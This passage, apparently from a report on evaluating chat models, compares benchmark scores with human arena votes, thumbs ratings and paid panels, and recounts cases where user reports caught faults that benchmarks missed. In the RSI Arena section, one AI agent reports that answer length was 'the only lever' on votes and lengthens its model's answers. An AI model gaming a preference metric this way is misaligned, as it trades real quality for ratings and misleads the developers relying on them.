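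The method also assumes that style matters equally for every voter and every question. Arena found in August 2025 that style had different effects on answers based on web searches, and went back to unadjusted ratings on that leaderboard while it studied the difference. Small arenas can't estimate the effects of style precisely. Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of length at 0.17 in their first round (95% interval −0.04 to 0.37) and 0.39 in their second.

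Other features can go into the same equation. Arena has tried controlling for the tone of an answer, with the same caveat that cheerful answers might also be better. Scale AI, a data company, runs a rival leaderboard, and its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes controls for length, formatting and loading time. Users benefit from speed, so whether to control for it depends on what the developer wants to know. A team choosing a product to launch might keep the unadjusted rating, since its users will see the formatting too, but a team deciding whether new training data improved the content of answers should look at the adjusted one.

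### How many votes a decision needs

If two models are evenly matched, the number of votes needed to estimate the win rate to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, is

n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / m².

For a margin of 5 percentage points, this gives about 384 votes. Halving the margin requires four times as many.

| Margin on the win rate | Votes between two models | Margin in rating points | Days at 250 votes a day | Days at 50 votes a day |
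|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | 384 | ±35 | 1.5 | 8 |
| ±3 points | 1,067 | ±21 | 4 | 21 |
| ±2 points | 2,401 | ±14 | 10 | 48 |
| ±1 point | 9,604 | ±7 | 38 | 192 |

These numbers are enough to estimate a win rate but not to detect a difference reliably. If the new model's true win rate is 52%, a test with 2,401 votes has only about an even chance of showing that it is better. An 80% chance requires about 4,900 votes.

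A rate of 250 votes a day would be good for a small lab. *Search Arena* (2025), a version of Arena for models that search the web, had Arena's existing audience and kept about 24,000 conversations from seven weeks. About half had a vote, or roughly 245 a day. After a first day of testing, RSI Arena collected between 151 and 701 valid votes a day, with the help of a conference and a livestream. Arena itself is far larger: LMArena reported about 53,000 votes in its first three months, and Gostev puts the total for text models at more than 5.5 million.

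Small labs also lose votes to ties and filters. In RSI Arena's first round, 1,003 of 1,685 votes were valid and decisive. At that rate, a lab would need about 645 votes to get 384 that favour one model or the other.

Spreading votes over many models makes the results less precise. Each agent-trained model in RSI Arena's first round had 213 to 276 valid battles, and the best one's rating had a 95% interval from 1,040 to 1,154. The interval for the next-best agent-trained model was 992 to 1,087, so the order of the two wasn't certain. To show this uncertainty, Arena publishes a "rank spread" for each model, which gives the best and worst positions consistent with all the models' intervals.

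A lab with little traffic can concentrate its votes on the comparison that matters. After their second round, Huang and colleagues spent a few hours testing only three models. NVIDIA's own chat model won 39 battles against the best agent-trained model and lost 18. It therefore won 68% of the decisive votes, with a margin of error of about 12 points, so 57 votes were enough to show that people preferred it before any adjustment for style. Neighbouring checkpoints will rarely differ by this much.

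Thumbs ratings compare versions much less efficiently than blind votes. Visitors rate each version separately, on different prompts, so measuring the difference between two approval rates near 50% with a margin of ±5 points takes about 768 ratings for each version. If people rate 0.6% of answers, as at Google, the lab would have to serve about 256,000 answers across both versions. At Search Arena's voting rate, 384 blind votes would take fewer than 800 conversations.

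### Whose reactions are missing

More votes reduce random error, but they don't make the voters typical of a product's users. Arena describes its participants as enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users, without giving proportions. RSI Arena recruited some of its voters at COLM, an academic conference on language models. People like these probably ask different questions from someone who wants help with a landlord.

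Labs seldom publish figures on who visits their playgrounds. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) has released usage logs, but from two tools for searching and summarising scientific papers, which attract a specialised audience. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) cautions that its findings may not apply to tools that people interact with differently. A lab will probably have to ask its own visitors who they are.

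Most visitors also leave no rating, and those who do may be unusual. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analyses thumbs ratings of Claude, warns that people may be more likely to rate answers that were notably good or notably bad. The effect on an approval rate can be large. Let q be the share of answers that satisfy people, a the chance that a satisfied person clicks thumbs up, and b the chance that a dissatisfied person clicks thumbs down. The share of thumbs that point up is

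qa / (qa + (1 − q)b).

Suppose 90% of answers are satisfactory, and dissatisfied people click a thumb 3% of the time, while satisfied people click 0.3% of the time. Only 47% of the ratings will then be thumbs up. If a redesigned page doubles the rate at which satisfied people click, the figure rises to 64% even though the model hasn't changed. A developer can still compare versions tested at the same time on the same page, as long as the new version doesn't change people's willingness to click.

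Many conversations are too short to reveal much. A third of those in the Google study contained only one user message, so there was no follow-up to analyse. In RSI Arena, only 86 of 1,291 valid battles included a follow-up question. Ratings based on such data will hardly reflect faults that develop over a long conversation, such as forgetting an earlier instruction.

Demanding questions are also scarce. Arena classes 5.5% of its prompts as expert-level, so a lab with a similar mix of visitors would need almost 44,000 votes in total to estimate a win rate on expert-level prompts to within 2 points.

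People can also approve of an answer that is wrong. Nam and colleagues note that a developer may be satisfied with a plausible but subtly incorrect answer, or annoyed by a correct one they don't understand. Huang and colleagues cite earlier research in which people noticed fewer errors in confident answers. Filters can't correct for this. A minimum reading time ensures that voters had time to read both answers, but checking a date or dosage takes longer, and someone who asked because they didn't know the answer may have no easy way to check it.

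### Limits on reading conversations

To find out why people disliked an answer, a developer usually has to read the conversation, which may contain private information. Ai2's *Privacy Notice* (2026) lists prompts and uploaded files among the personal data the institute may collect. For research and service improvements, Ai2 relies mainly on "legitimate interest", a legal basis that doesn't require each person's consent. It must still get consent, where the law requires it, before making materially different use of data it already holds. Its terms also forbid users from submitting sensitive or confidential information without a separate agreement. If users comply, the playground will produce little evidence about how a model handles medical records or legal disputes.

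Business customers often share less. In its playground for software developers, OpenAI disables feedback unless the owner of an organisation's account enables it. Members can then click a thumbs-down button to send OpenAI the conversation up to that point. Accounts that don't allow OpenAI to retain their data can't opt in, so the customers with the strictest confidentiality rules are missing from this feedback.

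How long developers store conversations affects what they can study later. Anthropic deletes unrated Claude conversations sooner than those users have rated. *Who's in Charge?* therefore had to use rated conversations to study changes over time, although these were known to be unrepresentative.

Arena uses automatic tools to strip personal and sensitive data from conversations before passing them to developers. This makes sharing safer but can also remove the context that explains a complaint. For example, if a visitor complains that a model confused two relatives, the developer may not be able to see the mistake.

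Another option is to ask for permission at the start. Ai2's *Open technologies* describes how, for WildChat, Ai2 offered free access to ChatGPT and GPT-4 to people who agreed to share their conversations. All of the conversations come from people willing to let researchers read them.

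## How closely benchmark scores and users' votes agree

A correlation shows how closely benchmark scores and human ratings agree across a set of models. It is 1 if the two rise together perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one falls steadily as the other rises. Published values range from below zero to 0.95 and depend heavily on which models the researchers compared.

### Four sizes of Llama 2

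Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025), in *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, compared 160 benchmarks with people's ratings of four Llama 2 chat models (7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters). They paid 2,104 annotators to compare answers from a Llama model with answers from GPT-3.5 and mark on a seven-point scale which they preferred and how strongly. At least three people judged each pair. The material included 11,291 single questions, such as how to make minestrone soup, and 2,081 longer conversations. The researchers averaged the ratings by type of request, giving 55 human measures to compare with each benchmark.

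Most benchmarks correlated strongly with most of the human measures. The best predictors included MMLU's questions on nutrition and sociology. Ratings for answering open questions and for helping with language, such as making a sentence friendlier, were unrelated to scores on most benchmarks. On three measures, models with higher benchmark scores got worse ratings. One was safety, and the other two used prompts designed to provoke dishonest or harmful answers. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be easier to prompt into bad answers, or that the safety tests may be poor.

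Each of these correlations is based on only four models. If two measures are unrelated and normally distributed, their correlation across four models is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, so one in twenty such correlations will exceed 0.9 by chance. The 160 benchmarks and 55 human measures give 8,800 correlations, and about 440 would exceed 0.9 even if no benchmark were related to any human measure.

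Most of the correlations were positive because of model size, not chance. The larger Llama 2 models were better at most things, so any benchmark score that rises with size will correlate with any human rating that also does. The number of parameters would probably have predicted people's ratings about as well as MMLU did.

The same problem affects the paper's other results. Schaeffer and colleagues found that three underlying dimensions were enough to describe the whole table of correlations, and interpreted them as general ability plus subtler patterns such as safety. But four models can never produce more than three dimensions, because calculating a correlation removes the average and leaves only three independent differences. The researchers also predicted each model's human ratings from its benchmark scores, using the other three models to fit the prediction. The predictions were mostly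 close, but it is easy to guess that a 13-billion-parameter model will fall between the 7- and 34-billion-parameter models in the same family. The researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions from such a small sample. The study supports using benchmarks to tell a small model from a much larger one, but provides no evidence about comparing two checkpoints of the same size.

### Benchmarks and Arena's ranking

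Models from different companies are a harder test, since size no longer determines the order. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Auto-Arena*, took nine models that were then on Chatbot Arena, including GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 2 70B. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the models:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's positions in the two rankings.

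MMLU had a correlation of 0.56 with Arena's ranking, and GPQA had 0.37. The Open LLM Leaderboard, an average of six benchmarks, had a correlation of −0.15. Benchmarks that use an LLM judge to grade open-ended answers agreed with Arena much more closely, with correlations of 0.83 for MT-Bench and 0.86 for Arena-Hard, whose prompts come from Arena's users. With nine models, a correlation must exceed about 0.70 to be distinguishable from chance at the 5% level, so none of the three correlations for fixed-answer benchmarks is statistically significant. The sample is also too small to rank the LLM-judged benchmarks against each other.

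These models are long out of date, and newer figures show weaker agreement. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) ranks models by having an LLM judge compare each one with a fixed opponent, called an anchor. It uses Kendall's tau to compare these rankings with Arena's human ranking. Tau is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It was 0.48 on average, which means the rankings agreed on about 74% of pairs. Tau is usually lower than Spearman's correlation, and 0.48 corresponds to a ρ of roughly 0.67.

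The same rankings had a tau of 0.90 with the ranking the judge produced when it compared every model with every other, so using a single anchor wasn't the main cause of the disagreement with Arena. Most of the disagreement must come from the judge's preferences or the choice of prompts.

### Ten models trained from the same base

RSI Arena more closely resembles a developer choosing between its own models, because all ten competing chat models began as the same base model, NVIDIA's 30-billion-parameter Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. In late September and early October 2026, Huang and colleagues gave each of ten AI agents, including GPT-6 Astra, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, up to six days and 1,000 hours of graphics processor time to turn the base model into a chat model. The agents chose their own data, training methods and checkpoints. They were told that the result would be judged on hidden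 tests and by people, but their instructions named no benchmark.

Besides collecting public votes, the researchers ran 20 benchmarks, 16 for capability and four for safety. To put the benchmarks on one scale, they used NVIDIA's own chat version of the same base model, NVIDIA Instruct, as a reference. A model's progress on a benchmark is

g = 100 × (s_model − s_base) / (s_Instruct − s_base),

where s is the score. On IFBench, for example, the base model scored 15.0, NVIDIA Instruct 33.3 and the model trained by GPT-6 Astra 27.7, so the Astra-trained model had closed 12.7/18.3, or 69%, of the gap. Huang and colleagues calculated this for the 12 capability benchmarks on which NVIDIA Instruct led by more than 10 points, and used the median as the model's overall progress. The Astra-trained model came top with 76%, and the model trained by Step 5 Preview came last with 32%.

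Overall progress correlated with the human ratings at 0.73, or 0.72 after style control. With ten models, a correlation must be about 0.65 or higher to rule out chance, so the relationship is probably real, but its strength is very uncertain, with an approximate 95% interval of 0.2 to 0.9.

Individual benchmarks varied much more. The table shows their rank correlations with human votes, alongside the results from 2024.

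| Benchmark | What it tests | Nine models, 2024 | Ten models, RSI Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench | Real users' requests, graded by an LLM judge | – | 0.95 |
| Arena-Hard | Difficult requests, graded by an LLM judge | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| MT-Bench | Two-part questions, graded by an LLM judge | 0.83 | – |
| SciCode | Programming for scientific research | – | 0.82 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 0.37 | 0.77 |
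| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 0.56 | – |
| AIME 2026 | Competition mathematics | – | 0.10 |
| HMMT 2026 | Competition mathematics | – | −0.30 |

WildBench ranked the ten models almost as voters did. It put two in the same position and the other eight one place away, so the squared rank differences sum to 8 and Spearman's ρ is 1 − 48/990, or 0.95.

Part of this agreement may come from a shared source of prompts. Visitors without a question of their own could draw one from a bank that came mostly from WildChat, which is also the source of WildBench's prompts. Another part may come from style, since LLM judges and people both tend to favour long answers. In the published scores, WildBench's correlation with the style-controlled ratings is 0.88, which is still the strongest evidence in the study that an automatic score can stand in for votes.

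SciCode predicted votes almost as well as Arena-Hard, so LLM-judged chat benchmarks are not the only ones that can predict them. GPQA's correlation with votes was twice as high as in 2024, although this version used a harder subset of the questions. Correlations based on nine or ten models depend as much on which models were included as on the benchmark.

### Why the rankings differed

The model trained by Muse Spark 1.3 scored 66.7 on AIME 2026, compared with 20.0 for the next-best agent-trained model and 21.7 for NVIDIA Instruct. Voters ranked the model eighth of ten. Its training data contained long worked solutions, and it typically wrote about 6,500 tokens of reasoning before answering the AIME problems it solved. The voting site allowed 2,048 tokens per answer and hid the reasoning. In 8.6% of its answers there, the model reached the limit while still reasoning, and the site had to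 ask it for a final answer. Visitors therefore often saw short or rushed answers.

The researchers chose the token limit on the voting site, and a higher limit might have led to a better rating. NVIDIA Instruct ran with its reasoning mode off, which makes the Muse-trained model's lead on AIME look larger. AIME scores could hardly have ranked the other models reliably, since three of them solved none of the 30 problems.

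Other low scores came from the format of the answers. The GPQA test required a last line such as "Answer: C". The Step-trained model left this out of 1,504 of its 1,584 answers and scored 2.3%, although random guessing among four options would give about 25%. The model trained by GLM-5.3 scored 2.6 on MRCR, a test of finding details in long texts, because it left a required prefix off 400 of its 485 answers. These scores matter to a company whose software has to read the model's output, but they don't mean much to someone asking about science in a chat window.

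Human ratings were biased toward longer answers. The longer answer in a pair won 72% of decisive votes. It won 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. A model's median answer length had a correlation of 0.78 with its unadjusted rating, so length predicted the human ranking slightly better than the combined result of 12 benchmarks did.

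Voters who preferred longer answers were not necessarily rewarding padding. The lowest-rated model, trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, had a median answer length of 473 characters, and a fifth of its answers were under 150 characters, about the length of one sentence. Many people who asked for an explanation or advice would reasonably have wanted more. Style control raised this model's rating by 91 points, but it still ranked last. It also lowered NVIDIA Instruct's rating by 88 points and the Astra-trained model's by 66, which put them level at the top.

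Neither overall progress nor the votes measured safety. StrongREJECT measures how much useful help a model gives with harmful requests, and lower scores are safer. The base model scored 16.9, partly because its answers were rarely useful for anything. The models trained by Gemini, Grok and Muse scored 43.6, 34.4 and 31.4, while NVIDIA Instruct scored 1.0. Voters ranked the Grok-trained model second among the ten. Most visitors asked for things like analysis, explanations, facts, advice and mathematics, so few probably saw how it handled a dangerous request.

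### What happened when the agents received the votes

In the second stage, Huang and colleagues gave each agent the comparisons involving its own model, including the questions, both answers and the votes. They gave the agents three more days and about half the original computing budget, but didn't tell the agents about any patterns in the votes.

Four agents used the voters' choices for preference optimisation, and another four trained their models to imitate the preferred answers. GPT-6 Astra wrote 76 corrected answers itself. One agent concluded that answer length was "the only lever" on votes and pushed its model towards longer answers. Another chose prompts and checkpoints with a reward model that, by the agent's measurement, predicted votes about as well as length alone did.

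The ten new models then competed in a second arena, with NVIDIA Instruct as the common reference. Eight narrowed their gap to it, and the median gain was 28 rating points. The DeepSeek-trained model improved most, from 207 points behind to 35, as its median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. But length doesn't account for every result. The Step-trained model gained 98 points without changing its typical length, and the Astra-trained model kept its place after shortening its median answer from 519 tokens to 305.

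A weakness of the count of eight out of ten is that all the gains are relative to NVIDIA Instruct, whose rating in the first arena had a 95% interval from 990 to 1,200. If voters in that round overrated NVIDIA Instruct by chance, every agent's model would appear to have gained ground in the next one. With an interval that wide, a shared error of 28 points would not be surprising, but it couldn't explain the DeepSeek-trained model's much larger gain.

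Benchmark scores barely changed. Six of the ten models improved their overall progress, and the median change was 2 percentage points of the gap. The correlation between progress and voters' ratings fell from 0.72 to 0.30 with style control and from 0.73 to 0.19 without it. With only ten models, falls of this size could be due to chance. The models' ratings had also moved closer together, with 132 points between the best and worst instead of 208, and similar models are harder to rank correctly.

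Models that gained more on benchmarks did not tend to gain more in users' votes. The correlation between the two changes was −0.19, which is indistinguishable from zero. The DeepSeek-trained model gained 172 rating points but only 4 points of benchmark progress. The model trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash gained 68 rating points while its benchmark progress fell from 57% to 39%, largely because it had stopped ending its GPQA answers in the required format.

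Even WildBench was a poor guide to improvement. It still ranked the second-stage models much as people did, with a correlation of 0.79, but in the published scores, changes in WildBench had a correlation of only about 0.26 with changes in the gap to NVIDIA Instruct. WildBench reflected the DeepSeek-trained model's large improvement, from −27.2 to −17.3, but declined slightly for the Step- and MiniMax-trained models, which gained the next most with voters.

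Safety changed in both directions. The StrongREJECT score of the model trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash rose from 2.6 to 24.5, which means it became much more willing to help with harmful requests, even as its human rating went up. A higher rating can therefore hide a loss of safety, but this case is not evidence that users' feedback caused the loss, because MiniMax M3.1 Flash was the only agent that didn't train on votes. It used its model's own answers to public prompts and mathematics problems. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which did train on votes, lowered its model's score from 12.2 to 1.2.

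The experiment can't separate the effect of feedback from the effect of extra training, because no agent received the extra time without the votes. Each agent also ran only once, and a second run might have produced a quite different model. Huang and colleagues describe the results as evidence that agents can do this work, but not that they can do it reliably.

### A paid panel and GPT-5.6

Unlike RSI Arena, the HUMAINE leaderboard, run by the company Prolific, uses paid voters recruited by age, ethnicity and political affiliation. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes the method and covers 23,404 participants and 28 models. Participants in the US and UK choose a topic and send each message to two unnamed models at once. They must continue for at least three turns, then pick a winner overall and on four separate qualities.

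Prolific sells access to research participants, and VentureBeat describes its business as supplying human data. It therefore has a commercial interest in finding that benchmarks miss what people want, but it has published its data and method so that others can check them.

Benchmark scores and users' votes disagreed on GPT-5.6. OpenAI released it on July 9, 2026 in three versions: Sol for the hardest reasoning and long tasks, Terra for everyday business use, and Luna as the cheapest. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI said that Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, came within one point of Claude Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. A day after the release, *GPT-5.6 joins the HUMAINE leaderboard* (Bhatia, 2026) reported that Terra ranked 27th of 54 models, Luna 36th and Sol 38th. All three ranked below OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.2 Chat (11th),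 GPT-5.4 (16th) and GPT-5.5 (19th).

Within the family, people also ranked the models in the opposite order from the one their intended uses would suggest. Terra was expected to win 61% of comparisons with Sol. In 199 conversations that compared the two directly, participants who chose a side picked Terra 74% of the time on task performance and 61% of the time on communication style, so the preference was not simply a result of Terra being friendlier.

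Much of the disagreement comes from what people asked. Bhatia reports that fewer than 3% of HUMAINE conversations were requests for technical help, while about half were requests for information. Sol's strengths in coding and long tasks therefore had little chance to affect the vote. Around four in ten votes on task performance were ties, presumably because most models can handle an everyday question. Participants who preferred other models often complained that GPT-5.6's answers were brief or lacked warmth.

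The models' settings may have affected the ratings too. Petrova and colleagues ran every model with its default settings. If Prolific did the same in July, participants judged Sol with less reasoning than it used for its best benchmark results. The ratings were also only a day old, with about 1,100 comparisons per model. Bhatia considers this enough to place Luna and Sol between the mid-thirties and about 40th, but not to determine their exact ranks.

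Benchmark scores and the panel's ratings sometimes agree about new models. Google claimed leading scores on several benchmarks when it launched Gemini 3, and VentureBeat reported that the model also ranked first on HUMAINE. The GPT-5.6 result shows that a strong benchmark score doesn't guarantee a high rating from the general public, but a single launch can't show how often the two differ.

In HUMAINE, a model's rank within one age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but tenth among British people aged 55 and over. Yet Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, which covers a later and larger set of conversations, found that demographics explain only about 1% of how people judge. The findings are compatible because a small difference in taste is enough to reorder models with nearly equal ratings.

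Individual tastes seem to matter more than group membership. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) used about 115,000 Arena votes to estimate what different users value. Accuracy mattered most on average, but users varied widely in how much they valued it and in how much they liked features such as tables and long answers. The researchers then simulated a system that picked the best of ten models' answers for each user and prompt, and predicted that it would win 65% of comparisons with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model in their sample. The models it picked had an average benchmark score of 63, compared with 70 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

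These predictions come from a statistical model, and nobody has yet tested them with live votes. But they suggest that benchmarks and votes will still disagree somewhat, however good the benchmarks become. A score can identify the model that most people would choose, but many of them would still prefer a different one for a given question.

Asking people to vote on specific qualities gives useful results for only some of them. Participants in the study by Petrova and colleagues declared a tie 10% of the time when choosing an overall winner, but 65% of the time when judging trust, ethics and safety. Most ordinary conversations probably reveal little about those qualities. A developer therefore can't use votes like these to check whether a safety benchmark measures the right thing.

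### From comparing models to comparing versions

Most published correlations are based on how good different models are, but a team developing a model needs to know how much it changes from one version to the next. RSI Arena measures both, which is unusual, and found that WildBench scores matched people's ratings far better on how good models were than on how much they changed between versions.

Noise is one cause, and its effect follows from a standard formula. If two measures have a true correlation of ρ, the correlation that researchers observe will be about

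ρ × √(R₁ × R₂),

where R is the reliability of each measure, the share of its variation that comes from real differences rather than noise. Suppose each model's rating has a standard error of 20 points, about the same as in RSI Arena's second round. Among models whose true ratings have a standard deviation of 100 points, the reliability is 100²/(100² + 20²), or 0.96. Now suppose that the true changes from one version to the next have a standard deviation of 15 points. Each change contains the errors of two ratings, so its reliability is 15²/(15² + 2 × 20²), or 0.22.

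If the benchmark is equally reliable in each case and the true correlation is perfect, the team will observe a correlation of 0.96 between levels but only 0.22 between changes. A lab with around 200 votes per model therefore can't expect a small benchmark gain to predict a gain in its ratings, and the lack of correlation between changes in RSI Arena doesn't prove that benchmarks and votes measure different things.

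More votes and longer benchmarks would reduce the noise, but training can also change one measure without changing the other. The MiniMax-trained model lost benchmark points for omitting an "Answer:" line that voters didn't need. Adding detail to a model's answers can win votes without making it better at science questions. Such effects may be small compared with the differences in general ability among models from many companies, but they can account for most of the difference between two versions of one model.

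Ratings are less exact for comparing closely related models. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analysed 1.8 million Arena votes to see whether a single rating per model correctly predicts how such models fare against each other. The single rating tended to understate the winner's lead. Results against the same other models predicted that Llama 3 70B would beat Llama 3 8B in 60.3% of decisive votes, but it won 64.7%.

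For versions of the same model, Bakshi and colleagues found that the log-odds of winning were 1.37 times as large as the ratings implied. This turns a predicted win rate of 55% into 57%, and 70% into 76%. The multiplier drops to 1.19 when the analysis counts each tie as half a win for each model. A smaller set of votes from 2025 suggests the same effect but is too small to confirm it for versions alone. A likely reason for the effect is that related models share most of their habits, so voters focus on the few things that differ. Unrelated models differ in many ways, which makes the choice more a matter of taste.

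Voters also declare more ties between versions of the same model (44%, compared with 35% for unrelated models), but the clearer preference in the remaining votes more than makes up for this. With a true win rate of 55%, a lab needs 384 decisive votes for a margin of error as small as the lead, or about 590 votes in total if 35% are ties. With a win rate of 57%, it needs about 206 decisive votes, or about 370 in total if 44% are ties. A lab that wants to know whether its new version is better should therefore test it directly against the old one, instead of comparing the ratings each earned against other companies' models.

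A direct comparison also protects against changes in the voters. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* examines Arena votes on fixed versions of models over many months and argues that people's standards have risen. A lab that compares a new version's approval rate with its predecessor's from months earlier may therefore conclude that the model got worse when users had only become stricter.

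## Faults that people notice and benchmarks miss

A new version of a chat model can keep all its benchmark scores and still have a fault that anyone would notice within a few minutes of use. The documented cases have different causes, and the cause largely determines whether a better benchmark would have helped. Some of the faults were in the servers or the product around the model, not in the model itself.

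### A bug in the training data

Hugging Face trained a small model called SmolLM3 in 2025. Its benchmark scores looked fine after an early round of supervised fine-tuning, according to the company's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025). But when staff used the system prompt to give the model a character to play, such as a pirate, it consistently ignored the instruction.

The cause was a bug in the software that prepared the training data. It replaced the system prompt in every example with a default one, which described a helpful assistant named SmolLM. Nearly two-thirds of the 96,555 examples came from datasets that use the system prompt to assign a character. In one example, a vampire gives advice about an iPhone, but the default prompt didn't mention a vampire. The trained model therefore tended to switch character at random in the middle of a conversation.

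Fixing the bug had no effect on the benchmark scores. The suite included IFEval, but IFEval puts its requirements in the user's message, so a model can do well on it while ignoring system prompts.

An earlier SmolLM model had an even more obvious fault. It answered greetings such as "How are you?" with equations after the team trained it on WebInstruct, a dataset that had seemed excellent. Hugging Face's own staff found both faults by chatting with the models, but a playground visitor who greeted the model could have found this one.

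### Faults in the servers

In August and early September 2025, many users complained that Claude's answers were getting worse. Anthropic eventually found three bugs in the systems that run its models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system selected lower-quality responses too often.

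The bugs overlapped, which made the complaints hard to interpret. According to Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), one bug affected Claude Sonnet 4 from August 5 to September 4 and became more common on August 29. Another affected Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from August 26 to September 5. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were affected in the worst hour, on August 31.

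Anthropic's evaluations did not pick up the problem. The company says this is partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Anthropic*). For example, a model may write a broken line of code, run the program, see the error and correct it. A benchmark that checks only the finished program will count this as a success, but a user who is watching sees the mistake and has to wait for the correction.

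Averaging also hides faults that affect only some requests. If a bug affects 16% of requests and lowers accuracy on those by 10 percentage points, the overall score falls by 1.6 points, about the same as the random variation between two GPQA runs of the same model. For most of the month the affected share was smaller, so the fall would have been smaller too. But a person who finds stray characters in the middle of a single answer can tell that something is wrong.

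Users' reports were also one of the few ways engineers could see the bad answers, because Anthropic's privacy rules limit their access to conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback. In the incident log, Anthropic thanks users for detailed reports that helped it isolate the bugs.

### Changes to the product

Users complained again in March 2026, this time about Claude Code, a tool in which Claude writes and edits software. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April, traces the complaints to three changes in the product.

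On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. Some users had been waiting so long that the program appeared to have frozen. The company's tests had detected slightly lower intelligence at medium effort and much shorter waits, but they couldn't measure whether users would accept the loss. People soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7.

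The second change was meant to make old sessions cheaper to resume. From March 26, if a user left a session idle for more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete Claude's earlier reasoning once, but a bug made it do so again on every later turn. Claude continued working but lost the record of why it had made its previous choices, so it seemed forgetful, repeated itself and used tools in odd ways. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated internal experiments, one of which hid the bug in most sessions, made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on April 10.

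The third change, on April 16, added an instruction to the system prompt. Claude Opus 4.7, released that day, tended to write at length, so Anthropic told it to use at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in final answers, unless the task needed more detail. The company had tested the instruction for several weeks and seen no decline in its usual evaluations. While investigating the complaints, it removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One of these tests showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

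Each change affected different users at different times, so the combined effect looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first had trouble distinguishing the complaints from normal variation in user feedback. Neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use initially reproduced the problems. The changes also didn't affect the API, the service through which other companies' software uses Claude, so an outsider who reran a benchmark through it would have found nothing wrong.

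### Inconsistent answers

A model can also score highly and still be unreliable, because most benchmarks measure average accuracy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could answer easy questions correctly every time. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them.

The benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families. Each family contains an original question and three variants, with changes to details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. The researchers gave each model six attempts at every question. If c of n attempts are correct, the chance that k attempts drawn at random are all correct is

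pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k).

Pass^k is much stricter than pass@k, which requires only one success. A model that gets a question right in five of six attempts has a pass@4 of 100% but a pass^4 of 33%. Multiplying the pass^4 values of the four questions in a family gives the chance that all 16 answers are correct.

| Model | One attempt correct | Four attempts at one question all correct | All 16 answers in a family correct |
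|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

The five best models scored between 96% and 98% on a single attempt, but averaged 86% when all 16 answers had to be correct. If errors occurred at random, a model with 97% accuracy would get all 16 right 61% of the time. The real figure is higher because errors cluster on particular questions. Among the top 12 models, most families with failures had them on only one of the four questions.

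Reducing a model's reasoning can harm its consistency much more than its average accuracy. When Kelly and colleagues switched GPT-6.2 Astra from very high to low effort, its accuracy on one attempt fell by 2.9 points and its score for all 16 answers fell by 18.1. Claude Opus 5.5, however, lost only 1.9 points on each measure. A loss of consistency like Astra's might explain why Claude Code's users objected to a change that looked small in Anthropic's tests.

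About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading images, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a position. People are likely to notice these mistakes because they find such tasks easy. In the researchers' comparison, humans did best on visual questions and worst on mathematics and reasoning, while the models did the opposite.

Kelly and colleagues deliberately collected weak spots, keeping a question only if it had caused at least one failure in a panel of models, so the results don't show how often models fail in ordinary use. Most of the 18 models in the main results came out after question collection had ended, which makes the comparison between models fairer but doesn't make the questions typical. Human testers got about 91% of the original questions right. They had one attempt each and did not see the variants, so there is no human score for consistency.

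### Information lost between model and user

Some failures happen even though the model can give the correct answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine themselves in an everyday medical scenario, list the conditions that might explain it, and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or any source they would normally use at home. Doctors wrote the scenarios and provided the correct answers.

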